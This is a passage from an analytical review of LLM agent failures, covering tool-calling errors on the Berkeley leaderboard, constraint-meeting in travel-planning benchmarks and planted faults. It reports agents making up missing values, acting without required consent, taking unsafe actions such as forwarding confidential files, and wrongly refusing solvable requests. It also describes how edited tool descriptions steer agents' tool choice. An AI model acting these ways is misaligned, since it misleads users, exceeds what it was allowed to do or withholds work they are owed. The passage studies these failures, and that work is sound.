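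Broad categories also make it easy to find the same failures in different benchmarks. Almost any failed task involves a bad action, poor monitoring or a wrong judgement of the outcome, so TRACE's three categories would probably fit most benchmarks whatever the agents did. *UniACE* (2026) applies one set of six categories to three benchmarks. One of these categories, for actions that are valid in form but inconsistent with the goal, could include a duplicate flight booking, a misguided code edit or a pointless web search.

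Narrower names can also change meaning between papers. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a failure in which forecasting agents settled on a midpoint, and concludes that no MAST mode fits it cleanly. It names mode 2.4 as the nearest and describes it as agents reaching different interpretations of the same target, but in MAST, mode 2.4 is information withholding.

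Papers on agent failures also borrow from one another. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) includes premature termination, step loops and actions that contradict the agent's reasoning. All three resemble MAST modes, but the paper used MAST as one of its sources. Deshpande and colleagues cite ToolScan for their category of repeated tool calls. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applies MAST to a new benchmark of IT operations. Cemri and two other members of the MAST team co-wrote it, so it extends MAST to new tasks but is not an independent check of it.

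The borrowing can extend to the numbers. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* presents a chart of MAST failures as rates in its own runs. But its figures for inter-agent misalignment and for three of the modes in that category are identical to the shares that Cemri and colleagues published for different systems. The chart almost certainly reproduces MAST's figures, and anybody who took it for a replication would be counting the same data twice. (The paper's comparison of failed and successful runs uses different numbers.)

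Even a model that labels traces can reproduce earlier categories. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* used a model to invent reusable tags for each failed run, but the prompt included examples such as "premature consensus", "tool misuse" and "failed recovery". A model will tend to repeat tags like these whether or not they describe the failure best.

Another limitation is the age of the models tested. The Oxford synthesis includes many results from models from 2023 to 2025, and some go back to GPT-4. Roig's three models all date from 2025, and neither he nor Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested the models that now lead the rankings. The evidence therefore supports recurrence among older or smaller models, but it doesn't show whether newer ones still fail in these ways.

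These objections weaken the claim but do not overturn it. The evidence is strongest for narrow, observable faults such as malformed calls and guessed names, which separate teams have found in different tasks. It is weaker for broad categories such as "planning", where much of the agreement is only that teams use the same name.

### The same failures at different rates

Even where a kind of failure clearly recurs, its frequency varies widely. *MASLab* (2025) ran AgentVerse, a multi-agent system, with the same model on three sets of questions. AgentVerse starts by having a model list a team of agents in a fixed format, and the run can't produce an answer if the format is wrong. Such errors made up about 22% of failures on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, 53% on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro and 57% on mathematics problems. (The published GPQA-Diamond figures add up to 102%,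 so one of them must be slightly off.)

The mix of failures also changes with the strength of the model. In *WorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents working in many languages, the stronger models failed mostly by producing the wrong output, while the smallest mostly reached the step limit, which accounted for 43% of failures by EuroLLM-9B. *MAESTRO* also found that each model it tested had a distinct profile of failures.

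Which failures occur also depends on the task and the system's design. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied MAST to agents that could consult a stronger model. Ignored advice made up a substantial share of failures on SWE-bench when the agent didn't choose when to consult, but it was much less common on τ²-bench.

Some of the variation comes from how failures are counted. *Aegis* (2025) labelled 142 failed runs from five sets of tasks, but recorded only the first unsuccessful part of each run and ignored mistakes that the agent corrected. MAST records every failure mode in a run. A run in which the agent misread a file, repeated a search and then stopped early would count as one failure in *Aegis* and could count as three in MAST.

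## Choosing a tool and filling in its arguments

Malformed calls and guessed names both arise while an agent prepares a single tool call. The agent has to decide whether it needs a tool, which one to use, what arguments to supply and when to make the call relative to others. It then has to read the result correctly.

### The decisions behind a call

Developers call a tool's entry in the prompt its schema. In the flight example, suppose that changing a flight also requires the number of bags. The schema might look like this:

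```json
{
  "name": "change_flight",
  "description": "Move an existing booking to another flight",
  "parameters": {
    "booking": {"type": "string"},
    "flight": {"type": "string"},
    "bags": {"type": "integer"}
  },
  "required": ["booking", "flight", "bags"]
}
```

The passenger wants the evening flight, E70, and hasn't mentioned any bags. The table below pairs an invented mistake for each decision with the closest of the seven error types in *ToolScan*.

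| Decision | Faulty action | What is wrong | ToolScan's error types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to call a tool | `search_flights(date="2027-03-07")` | The passenger was only asking about vegetarian meals, which no tool covers | Too few calls; repeated calls |
| Which tool | `reschedule_flight(booking="K41", flight="E70")` | There is no such tool | Wrong function name |
| What arguments | `change_flight(booking="K41", flight="E70", bags=1)` | The agent made up the number of bags | Wrong argument name, value or type |
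| In what order | `change_flight(...)`, then `search_flights(...)` | The agent changes the booking before looking up the price | None |
| How to read the result | `change_flight(...)` returns "waitlisted" | The agent tells the passenger that the seat is confirmed | None |

ToolScan's remaining error type, invalid format, covers calls the harness can't parse, such as one with a missing bracket. An agent can make every decision correctly and still fail this way.

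ToolScan has no separate error type for choosing a real but unsuitable tool. When a model used `get_patent_with_title` instead of `get_patent_with_title_and_date`, ToolScan classified this as too few calls because the necessary call was missing. It used the same label when GPT-4 looked up a film's details but not where to stream it, although the user had asked for both. Too few calls was the most common error in ToolScan's tests, probably in part because the label covers such different mistakes.

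The wrong arguments were often small slips. When asked for jokes about food, GPT-3.5 requested the category "workplace". A Llama model wrote `releasestart` where the tool expected `startyear`. Another model put quotation marks around `True`, which turned a true-or-false value into text. A tool can reject a wrong argument name or type, but it will accept "workplace" as a valid category and return jokes on the wrong topic.

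ToolScan also shows that similar success rates can hide different faults. GPT-4 completed 73% of its 150 requests and GPT-4o completed 70%, but on the measure for too few calls, where 1 means no errors, GPT-4 scored 0.84 and GPT-4o scored 0.59. ToolScan's error measures probably make errors look rarer than they are, because they divide the number of faulty calls by the maximum number of steps allowed rather than by the number of calls the model made. All 13 models tested are well behind current ones.

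Other benchmarks cover decisions that ToolScan leaves out. For example, *ToolFailBench* (2026) has separate categories for skipping a necessary tool, calling an unnecessary one, ignoring a tool's result and making up a result.

### How the Berkeley leaderboard checks a call

The best-known test of these decisions is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) reported that the best models excelled at single-turn calls but still struggled with memory, changing circumstances and long tasks. The current version, V4, has 5,106 test cases, according to *bfcl v4*, EvalScope's guide to running the benchmark.

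In a single-turn case, the model receives one request and one or more schemas, and a program compares its call with the accepted answer. The program first converts the call into a syntax tree, which separates the function name from the argument names and values. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) explains that this lets the checker accept arguments in a different order but still check their types strictly. For example, `change_flight(flight="E70", booking="K41", bags=2)` would pass, but the same call with `bags="2"` would not.

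The checker sometimes rejects correct calls. *Switchcraft* (2026) gives examples and fixes for them. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) also points out that the functions in its Berkeley tests only return the arguments they receive, so the tests measure whether a model can write a call but not whether it can use the result.

The multi-turn cases do require the model to use the results of its calls. They consist of 800 conversations in which the model works with simulated file systems, messages, share trading and travel bookings. After each turn, the grader compares the resulting state with that of a reference solution. The model can make up to 21 calls in a turn and correct its mistakes as it goes, but it must pass every turn to pass the conversation. According to *Critical-State RL* (2026), the grader penalises extra calls that change something but not extra lookups.

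A quarter of these conversations are missing a function at first, and another quarter are missing a value. In a missing-function case, the user asks for something that requires a tool not on the list. The agent should wait, or at most look something up, until the next message shows that the tool is available, and then make the call. In a missing-value case, the tool is available, but the user doesn't supply one of its required arguments until the following turn, so an agent that makes a change before then has guessed the value.

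*Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) gives V4 results by category for Qwen3-32B, an open model:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One call, one Python function available | 95.8% |
| One call, several functions available | 96.0% |
| One call, one function available, requests from real users | 88.0% |
| No suitable function | 80.0% |
| No suitable function, requests from real users | 73.4% |
| Multi-turn conversation, nothing missing | 63.5% |
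| Multi-turn conversation, function missing at first | 50.0% |
| Multi-turn conversation, value missing at first | 38.5% |

Part of the gap between single-turn and multi-turn scores arises because errors accumulate over successive calls. A model that got each call right 95.8% of the time, with independent errors, would get ten in a row right about 65% of the time. The further drop from 63.5% to 38.5% when a value is missing is harder to explain by length, and suggests a specific weakness in noticing what the user hasn't said. The gap can be even wider for smaller models. In *TOUMAII* (2026), Granite 4.1 3B scored 87.0% on the curated single-turn calls and 23.0% on the multi-turn conversations.

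Stronger models also fail many of the conversations. *RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports multi-turn scores of 61.3% for Claude Opus 4.5, 58.8% for GLM-4.7, 57.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 53.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. The percentages imply a sample of only 80 conversations, so the highest and lowest of these scores differ by just six conversations. The ranking could easily change on another run. In *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026), between 22 and 147 of the 800 verdicts changed when an open model repeated the conversations under effectively the same conditions.

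A high multi-turn score may also reflect practice on similar tasks. Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, partly on successful solutions from the benchmark. Its score on the 80 conversations rose from 11.3% to 85.0%, well above all four larger models, but it is unlikely to have become a better agent than them in general.

A model can score well on cases with no suitable function by never calling anything, so readers also need its score on cases that require a call to know whether it can tell when to call a tool. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model specialised in mathematical proofs, made only 10.8% of the simple Python calls correctly but scored 95.8% on cases with no suitable function. After further training on 100 examples of tool use, it made 93.5% of the simple calls correctly, but its score on cases with no suitable function fell to 21.7%.

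### How wording and position affect the choice

When two tools can do the same job, an agent has to choose between them by their names and descriptions. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, tested how much this choice depends on details unrelated to what the tools do. They added a second copy of the tool to each of 258 single-function requests from the Berkeley leaderboard. The two copies took the same arguments and had the same name except for a 1 or 2 at the end.

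When the two tools had identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. (A model may call both, so the figures can overlap.) Qwen2.5-7B correctly used the first in 76.7% of cases and never the second. Position is the obvious explanation, although the number in the name might have had some effect.

Faghih and colleagues then edited one description and left the other alone, testing each pair in both orders so that position wouldn't favour either tool. These are the shares of cases in which each model correctly used the edited and the original tool:

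| Change to the description | GPT-4.1: edited / original | Qwen2.5-7B: edited / original |
|---|---|---|
| Says the tool is the most effective and the model should call it whenever possible | 78.3% / 10.5% | 66.9% / 8.5% |
| Says the tool is actively maintained | 79.7% / 18.6% | 47.7% / 27.1% |
| Says Google developed it | 66.7% / 46.5% | 37.4% / 37.6% |
| Adds an example of its use | 47.3% / 41.9% | 46.7% / 29.3% |
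| Makes the description longer | 49.4% / 37.4% | 38.2% / 38.0% |
| Combines six edits | 75.6% / 6.2% | 69.6% / 6.2% |

The paper's main claim, that edited tools received over ten times more use, comes from the last row. It holds for these two models, but the team also used them to choose the edits. Across ten models, the combined edit beat the original by only about three to one (56.3% to 18.3%). Adding only the claim to be the most effective tool worked much better, at 81.8% to 7.3%. OpenAI's o4-mini never correctly used the original tool when the other carried this claim, but the combined edit barely affected its choice.

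GPT-4.1's overall accuracy stayed between about 78% and 81%, because either tool would give the right answer. A benchmark that checked only the outcome would miss the bias. The bias matters when the tools aren't identical, for example if one costs more or sends data to a company the user doesn't trust. Faghih and colleagues argue that making models less sensitive to wording won't be enough, since nothing in a description proves that it is true. They suggest giving agents a record of how each tool has performed, but they didn't test this.

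### Similar names and long lists

An agent can also choose the wrong tool when several are similar. ToolScan measured how many words the tool names in each set shared, ignoring words that appeared in every name. Models did worse on sets with more similar names, and were especially likely to leave out a necessary call. But the comparison used only ten requests per set, and a set of patent tools differs from a set of film tools in more than its names. A stronger test would rename the tools and leave everything else unchanged.

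Agents may also invent a tool when the available ones don't cover a request. When ToolScan added requirements that the tools couldn't meet, most models called more functions that didn't exist.

Albayaydh and colleagues conclude from studies with thousands of real tools that failures generally become more common as the list of tools grows longer and more varied. The effect differs greatly between models, and some still work well with a few dozen tools. A long list is more likely to contain near-duplicates and leaves less room to explain each tool.

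Leaving out the explanations causes problems too. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agents did office work in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and three other services, which together accept 198 kinds of request. The team checked the simulations against the real services to make sure the commands were realistic. Without documentation, the agents produced over a thousand errors by inventing commands. If the runs without documentation included all 11 combinations of model and harness, there were about 2,400 of them, or at least one such error for every two or three runs.

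Each of these errors at least produced a message that the command didn't exist. An agent that chooses the right command can still fill in the wrong arguments, and the service may not return an error.

### Guessing what the user left out

In the flight example, `bags=1` is a valid argument even if the passenger has two bags, so the mistake may go unnoticed until the passenger gets to the airport. An agent should look for the number in the booking and ask if it isn't there.

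Albayaydh and colleagues report that *NoisyToolBench*, a 2024 study of unclear requests, found that models tend to make up plausible values for missing arguments instead of asking. The study attributes this to the models' training, which rewards them for predicting the next piece of text. A plausible number is a likely continuation of `bags=` even when nobody has supplied one.

That plausibly explains why models can guess, but not why some guess more than others, since they all learn to predict text. The examples a model sees in later training probably matter too. Goedel-Prover-V2 started making unsuitable calls after training on just 100 examples of tool use. If a call is the right response in nearly every example, a model has little opportunity to learn when not to call a tool.

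*Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) tests how well recent models choose between acting and waiting. It uses 223 pairs of cases from the Berkeley conversations in which a function or value is missing. The paper's percentages are consistent with scoring each pair as two separate decisions, so a model that always acted would presumably score about 50%.

| Model | Function missing | Value missing |
|---|---|---|
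| GPT-5.4 | 79.7% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 74.6% | 82.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 75.9% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73.3% | 78.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65.5% | 70.1% |

Even GPT-5.4 made the wrong decision about one time in five. Most models did slightly worse when a function was missing, perhaps because they had to notice a gap in the list of tools rather than in the user's request. Some apparent mistakes were defensible, because models sometimes found another way to do what the user wanted or completed the parts of a request that didn't depend on the missing function. Giving credit for both raised the scores by only 2.9 to 5.2 percentage points, so most of the errors remain.

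The leaderboard's official scores don't reveal this weakness. Among the seven models in the study, the official score on the same cases was almost unrelated to the accuracy of these decisions (rank correlation −0.11, although seven models are too few for a firm conclusion). A model can wait when it should and then fail the conversation because of an unrelated mistake.

The official test also gives a good question like "How many bags do you have?" no more credit than a flat refusal like "I can't do that", because the next message supplies the missing function or value whatever the agent says. Training an agent to maximise this score would teach it to wait for missing information, but not to ask for it.

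### Remedies and the errors they leave

Some software can prevent a model from writing anything that doesn't fit the schema. If this works properly, it rules out malformed calls, invented names and wrong types, but it can't check whether the agent chose the right tool or the right value. It could also encourage guessing, because a call to `change_flight` must contain a whole number of bags even when the agent doesn't have that information. A developer could reduce this risk by letting the agent enter "unknown" and having the tool respond with a request for the number.

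Results for structured calls are mixed. Albayaydh and colleagues cite Berkeley results in which models using a dedicated function-calling mode made the wrong number of calls about 77.5 times on average, versus 21 for models given the tools in an ordinary prompt. The ToolScan team found that the older models it tested made more formatting errors when they had to write calls in JSON, the format of the schema above. Neither comparison used strict schema enforcement, which would have blocked the formatting errors.

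A simpler remedy is to check each call and tell the model what is wrong with it. In ToolScan, the harness reported invalid formats, unknown functions, and wrong argument names or types, and listed the valid options. Models completed more tasks with this feedback. Without it, they often repeated the same mistake. But this check would also accept `bags=1`, so it doesn't catch plausible guesses.

When the list of tools is long, a developer can add a search step that shows the model only the tools that seem relevant. This should reduce confusion between similar tools. But if the search misses the tool the agent needs, the agent is in the same position as in the missing-function tests, where GPT-5.4 made the wrong decision in a fifth of cases.

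Li and colleagues instead gave their agents a short guide to each service, with fuller documentation available when needed. With these guides and ten general rules of conduct, the agents had success rates of 39% to 64%. They still took unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of attempts at the safety tasks, which included requests to forward confidential files.

Training can change how readily a model calls tools, but it often reduces one kind of error while increasing another. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), training a small model on a cleaned set of examples raised its multi-turn score from 21.9% to 26.6%, but its accuracy at recognising that no function was suitable fell from 88.8% to 75.0%. On single-turn tests, training on the uncleaned examples made the model better at declining to call a function but lowered its score on the curated calls by 57 percentage points. More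 data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *TOUMAII*, eight versions of Granite 4.1 3B, each trained on a different set of 50,000 examples, all scored lower than the original on multi-turn conversations.

The most direct remedy for guessing is to make the agent ask before any change that depends on a value the user hasn't given. Putting the rule in the prompt probably isn't enough, since Cao and colleagues found τ-bench agents acting without the consent the policy required. A harness could enforce the rule by blocking `change_flight` until the passenger has confirmed the flight, the price and the number of bags. This would catch the invented bag if the passenger reads the message before confirming. It would also add a question to every routine change, even when the agent already had everything it needed.

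## Plans that must meet several constraints at once

An agent can make every tool call correctly and still produce an unusable plan. A trip might have real flights, a suitable hotel and good restaurants, but exceed the traveller's budget by $60. Planning benchmarks therefore report how often plans meet each constraint and how often they meet all of them, and the second rate is usually far lower.

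### From single constraints to whole plans

Suppose a plan has eight constraints and an agent meets each of them 90% of the time. If the constraints are independent, so that meeting one doesn't change the chance of meeting another, the share of plans that meet all eight is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

Only 43% of the plans are fully valid, although the average plan meets 7.2 of its eight constraints. For 90% of plans to be valid, the agent would have to meet each constraint about 98.7% of the time.

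If eight constraints are each met by 90% of plans, but failures on them are not independent, the share of plans that meet all eight could be anywhere from 20% to 90%. It is 90% if the same plans fail all eight constraints. It is 20% if no plan fails more than one, because a different 10% of plans then fails each constraint, for a total of 80%.

Constraints often depend on each other because they share a resource such as money or time. In an invented example, a traveller has $900 for a two-night trip, and the agent's draft costs $960. Each of these repairs brings the cost within the budget but breaks something else:

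| Repair | Saving | New problem |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the hotel with a cheaper flat | $80 | The flat has a minimum stay of three nights |
| Take a later flight out | $90 | The traveller lands after that afternoon's museum visit |
| Have both dinners at the cheapest restaurant | $65 | The traveller wanted a different restaurant each night |

The later flight would work if the agent also moved the museum visit to the next day. An agent that fixes one fault at a time without reconsidering its other choices could easily miss this.

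Dependence between constraints can also raise the success rate, because a method that works once may work again and an easy task makes every constraint easier to meet. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a game in which teams of agents work out which wires to cut, teams succeeded 79% of the time when they had to make one cut. If success on each cut were independent, they would complete five cuts 31% of the time. They did so 52% of the time, apparently because they could reuse the procedure that had worked for the first cut.

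Albayaydh and colleagues compare agents' failures to meet several constraints at once with the "compositionality gap" in research on reasoning, where models do better on the parts of a problem than on the whole. Some of this gap arises because the probabilities of meeting each constraint multiply. An agent that met each constraint only 90% of the time would meet all of them less often, even if it never forgot a constraint or made a bad repair.

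### TravelPlanner's two sets of scores

The main example is *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,225 travel requests. The agent must plan a trip of three, five or seven days, using six tools to search a fixed database of about four million records. Graduate students wrote a valid plan for each request, so every task has at least one solution. To avoid overly generous budgets, the researchers based them on the costs of these plans.

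The grader checks hard constraints, which come from the request, and eight commonsense constraints, which apply to every plan. The hard constraints always include a budget, and harder tasks add requirements such as a type of room, a cuisine or no flights. To meet the commonsense constraints, a plan must use only places and transport in the database, include everything essential, keep each day's activities in the right city and follow a sensible route. It must also respect each property's minimum stay and not repeat restaurants or attractions or combine conflicting forms of transport.

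The micro pass rate is the share of individual constraints met across all plans, and the macro pass rate is the share of plans that meet every constraint of a given kind. If one plan meets all eight commonsense constraints and another meets six, the micro rate is 14/16, or 87.5%, but the macro rate is 50%. The final pass rate is the share of plans that meet every constraint of both kinds.

These are GPT-4-Turbo's results on the 1,000 test tasks. In one setting it had to search for information, and in the other it received the destination cities and all the information it needed:

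| Measure | Searches for information | Receives information |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense constraints met | 63.3% | 80.6% |
| Plans meeting all commonsense constraints | 2.0% | 15.2% |
| Hard constraints met | 10.5% | 44.3% |
| Plans meeting all hard constraints | 5.5% | 23.1% |
| Fully valid plans | 0.6% | 4.4% |

The benchmark's best-known result, the 0.6%, describes a model that is long out of date. The gap between the micro and macro rates is of more lasting interest. If GPT-4-Turbo had met each of the eight commonsense constraints independently 80.6% of the time, about 18% of its plans would have met all of them, close to the actual 15.2%.

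That match is partly luck, because the eight rates were far from equal. When given the information, GPT-4-Turbo never repeated an attraction, but it respected the minimum stay in only 29% to 37% of plans, depending on task difficulty. Multiplying the separate rates gives about 12%, so the plans met all the constraints slightly more often than independence would predict. The minimum stay alone would have kept the final pass rate below about a third, even if the agent had met every other constraint. A low score for whole plans can come from one serious weakness as well as from many small ones.

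Other travel benchmarks show a similar gap. In *TripTailor* (2025), GPT-4o's plans met 76.7% of the criteria for a reasonable trip, but only 22.6% of the plans met all of them.

### Results with a solver

*Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to describe the problem and a solver called Z3 to search for a plan. The model breaks the request into steps, such as requiring the outward journey on the first day and the return on the last, and turns them into code that states each constraint as a logical formula. Given enough time, Z3 will find a plan that satisfies all the formulas or prove that none exists. It reached the 30-minute limit on 1.3% of the requests.

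Hao and colleagues' method produced valid plans for 93.9% of the test requests. Albayaydh and colleagues cite this work for a best result of about 65%, but Hao and colleagues attribute that figure to LLM-Modulo, an earlier system in which outside checkers criticise a model's drafts.

A harness can also reach high scores by refining drafts repeatedly. *TriFlow* (2025) splits the work into retrieving information, planning and up to eight rounds of refinement. It claims to match or slightly beat the best earlier method, FormalVerify. If FormalVerify is the method of Hao and colleagues, their own paper reports a higher score for it on the same 180 validation tasks, 93.3% against TriFlow's 91.1%.

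| Model | Help in meeting the constraints | TravelPlanner tasks | Fully valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | None | Test | 4.4% |
| o1-preview | None | Validation | 10.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Outside checkers (LLM-Modulo) | Not specified | 20% |
| o1-preview | Outside checkers (LLM-Modulo) | Not specified | 65% |
| GPT-4o | Staged planning and refinement (*TriFlow*) | Validation | 91.1% |
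| Mistral-Large | Solver | Test | 67.8% |
| GPT-4 | Solver | Test | 90.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Solver | Test | 93.9% |
| GPT-4 | Solver, after filling in a fixed form | Test | 97.0% |

The two models without help received all the information they needed. The harness affected the score far more than switching from GPT-4-Turbo to o1-preview did.

### Newer models without a solver

The unaided results in that table date from 2024, but two benchmarks from 2026 tested much newer models. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) required agents to schedule trips to the minute and to choose the best combination of products and coupons for a shopping basket. The travel plans had to pass eight groups of commonsense checks and meet all the user's personal requirements.

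GPT-5.2 did best on travel. On average it passed 88.5% of the commonsense groups, and it met all the personal requirements in 83.3% of cases. Its composite score, which averages the two, was 85.8, but only 35.0% of its plans were fully valid. Claude Opus 4.5 had a composite score of 75.1, and 22.7% of its plans were fully valid. In shopping, GPT-5.2 put 84.8% of the right products in the basket but got the whole basket right only 54.2% of the time.

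If failures were independent, GPT-5.2's average pass rates would give at most 0.885⁸ × 0.833, or about 31% fully valid travel plans. The same calculation gives about 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, half the actual figure. Unequal rates would make these predictions even lower, so failures must tend to occur in the same plans. This overlap makes the headline score higher than it would be with independent failures, but most plans are still invalid.

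*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher score on a different test, which has 533 solvable travel requests and 267 impossible ones. Fixed rules check each plan on up to nine measures, including the budget, opening hours, travel times and whether every booking exists. GPT-5.6 produced fully valid plans for 46.2% of the solvable requests, ahead of Kimi-K2.5 at 17.1%. The median across the 15 models was 6.6%. Each agent could make only 15 searches per task, and the study included no Claude models.

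GPT-5.6 passed eight of the nine measures between 86.7% and 99.6% of the time. On the ninth, meeting needs the traveller hadn't stated, it passed 46.3% of the relevant tasks. For example, a request might mention pets, and the agent must work out which hotel facilities to look for. The agents never saw the grader's lists of suitable facilities. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they drew up the lists themselves and that no survey establishes these exact requirements. Some failures may therefore reflect disagreement about what a traveller needs.

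That measure greatly affects the total. The published percentages imply that GPT-5.6 wrongly refused about 27 of the solvable requests, and a refusal fails every applicable measure. Those refusals would account for nearly all its failures on budget, real bookings and covering every city. If the test had ignored unstated needs, GPT-5.6 would probably have passed 78% to 86% of the solvable requests. For this model, the 46.2% is mainly evidence of trouble with unstated needs, and only weak evidence that it can't meet several stated needs at once.

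### Why plans fail

Some plans fail because the agent never gathered the information it needed. On seven-day trips in TravelPlanner, GPT-4-Turbo recorded an average of 0.8 flight searches in its notes, while the reference plans needed four. When it received the information without having to search, the share of plans using only real entries rose from about a third to about three quarters. This is fairly strong evidence because the same model did the same tasks with and without the information. But more than 95% of its plans still failed, so missing information can't have been the only serious problem.

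Newer agents also skip searches. In DeepPlanning, Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes didn't look up journey times between places, and it skipped this step more often as the number of attractions grew. Models that made more tool calls generally scored higher, with GPT-5.2 averaging about 224 calls per task. The extra searches may not have caused the higher scores, because stronger models may also be more thorough.

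TravelPlanner gives mixed evidence for another common explanation, that agents drop constraints as a plan grows. Lower scores on longer requests don't show this by themselves, because adding constraints reduces the share of fully valid plans even if the agent handles each one as well as before. A better test is whether the success rate on an individual constraint falls when the request contains others. In TravelPlanner, GPT-4-Turbo met the budget in 37.4% of easy tasks and 25.1% of hard ones. With more constraints, it also did worse on cuisine but better on room types and house rules.

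Individual plans do contain omissions that look like forgetting. *Planner-R1* (2025) gives TravelPlanner examples in which GPT-5 chose the same restaurant twice or failed to bring the traveller home. The paper uses them to show the advantages of its own trained models, so they show that these faults occur but not how often. In *Behavior2Trip* (2026), people read 180 runs and found that the plans were usually complete and in the right format but often ignored distances, time limits or the user's preferences. A finished plan doesn't show whether the agent forgot a constraint or never considered it.

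An agent that repairs one part of a plan could plausibly break another, but there is little direct evidence that this happens. Zhang and colleagues labelled 80 failed travel runs by Claude Opus 4.5, each of which could have several problems. They recorded 101 problems with the plan as a whole, such as overlapping activities and too many similar restaurants, more than in any other category. However, the labels describe only the resulting plan, and the agent could have introduced the same problems in its first draft. To show that a repair caused them, researchers would need to compare the plan before and after the change.

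Coding provides more suggestive evidence. *SWE-IF* (2025) found that most leading models scored below 50 when they had to follow three or more instructions at once. Models followed instructions better when they worked through successive edits, but the code's functionality didn't show the same improvement. An edit can satisfy the latest instruction and damage something else.

Hao and colleagues also tested repairs to 39 impossible travel requests, 27 of which had more than one conflict. When GPT-4 proposed all its changes at once without a solver, it made an average of 25.2% of the requests solvable. With solver feedback and up to ten rounds, the average rose to 78.6%. Some of the improvement must come from more attempts, but the model's unchecked repairs missed many conflicts.

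Some harnesses reduce the need for repairs by tracking constraints in software. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) uses a version of TravelPlanner that shows the agent how much money is left after each choice. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) also removes a restaurant from the options once the agent has used it. But its agent can retry only the current decision, so if an expensive flight leaves too little for a hotel, it can't go back and change the flight.

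Many agents also submit plans without checking them as a whole. TREK gave every agent a free tool with the same travel-time calculation that the grader used. DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed within budget in 91.4% of the solvable tasks, but left enough time for every journey in only 14.6%. Either it didn't check most of these journeys or it didn't act on the results. Kimi-K2.5 failed to leave enough travel time in about half of the tasks.

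o1-preview's TravelPlanner score rose from 10% to 65% when LLM-Modulo added outside checkers, which is the best evidence that checking matters. The model could produce many more valid plans when something else pointed out the faults than it did alone. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the checks from that of extra attempts. It also doesn't show whether the model, when working alone, failed to look for faults or looked and missed them.

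### Would a person use a solver too?

A travel agent would add up the costs in a spreadsheet and let a booking system rule out impossible connections. Judging a language model without such tools may therefore seem unfair, and a low score may be a poor guide to how a product that has them performs. The results with Z3 support this objection, since GPT-4 went from failing nearly every TravelPlanner task to solving nine out of ten. *DeepTravel* (2025) reports that human annotators passed 82.58% of the plans its specially trained agent made in live use. The annotators applied different criteria from TravelPlanner's, but the result is another reason not to treat a general model's benchmark score as a finished product's failure rate.

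A solver still needs the constraints to be stated correctly. If the traveller has a dog and the model doesn't include this in the formulas it gives the solver, the solver can return a plan that meets every constraint it was given but uses a hotel that refuses dogs. The quality of the model's translation made a large difference even on TravelPlanner. With the same solver, Claude 3 Opus reached 93.9% and Mistral-Large only 67.8%. GPT-4 improved from 90.2% to 97.0% when it first filled in a form listing the details it needed to extract.

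Most of these translation failures were easy to notice because the system returned no plan. With Mistral-Large, the system returned no plan for 30.1% of the test tasks, but 97.0% of the plans it did return were valid. For all three models, only about 1% to 2% of tasks ended in an invalid plan. A user can respond to a missing plan more easily than to a wrong one that looks finished.

That result depends on knowing the kinds of constraint in advance. Hao and colleagues wrote examples covering nearly all the steps that TravelPlanner requires, so people had done much of the work of stating the rules. The method still helped in unfamiliar domains, but less reliably. On 25 warehouse problems, GPT-4o with the solver found the best solution 72% of the time, while GPT-4o alone never did. With the solver, it returned a worse solution in another 12% of cases, even though the solver was working correctly.

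A solver therefore largely resolves the objection about arithmetic and clashing bookings. It helps much less with the unstated needs that caused most of GPT-5.6's failures in TREK, because it can only enforce requirements it is given.

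## Unnoticed errors and how they grow over long tasks

An agent that invents a number of bags or overspends a budget can usually correct the mistake if it notices in time. Errors it misses do more damage because later steps rely on them, and longer tasks have more of these steps.

### The course of one error

In the flight example, the morning flight costs $130 more than the old one, and the $50 change fee brings the increase to $180, which exceeds the passenger's $150 limit. If `search_flights` times out when the agent looks for fares, that is an explicit error, because the tool returns an error message and the agent can search again.

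Suppose instead that the tool returns an outdated price difference of $30. With the fee, the morning flight appears to cost $80, less than the $120 evening flight. The outdated price difference is a silent fault, a wrong result or action that produces no error message. The agent offers the morning flight for $80, and the passenger accepts.

The agent gets another chance to catch the error when `change_flight` returns a receipt for $180. If it compares the receipt with its offer, it can move the passenger to the evening flight. Otherwise, it may report a cost of $80 and book a taxi for the morning arrival. Fixing the error then means changing two bookings instead of repeating one search. In a team of agents, others may also act on the wrong price.

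### Planting faults on purpose

Errors that agents miss in ordinary runs are hard to count because somebody has to find them first. In a fault-injection study, researchers deliberately break something and watch what the agent does next.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) planted four kinds of fault in 24 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard. Three produced an explicit error: a tool timed out, became unavailable, or rejected an argument as if it had been renamed. In the fourth, the call succeeded but returned a wrong value, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. Each fault occurred once per run, and the underlying data stayed correct.

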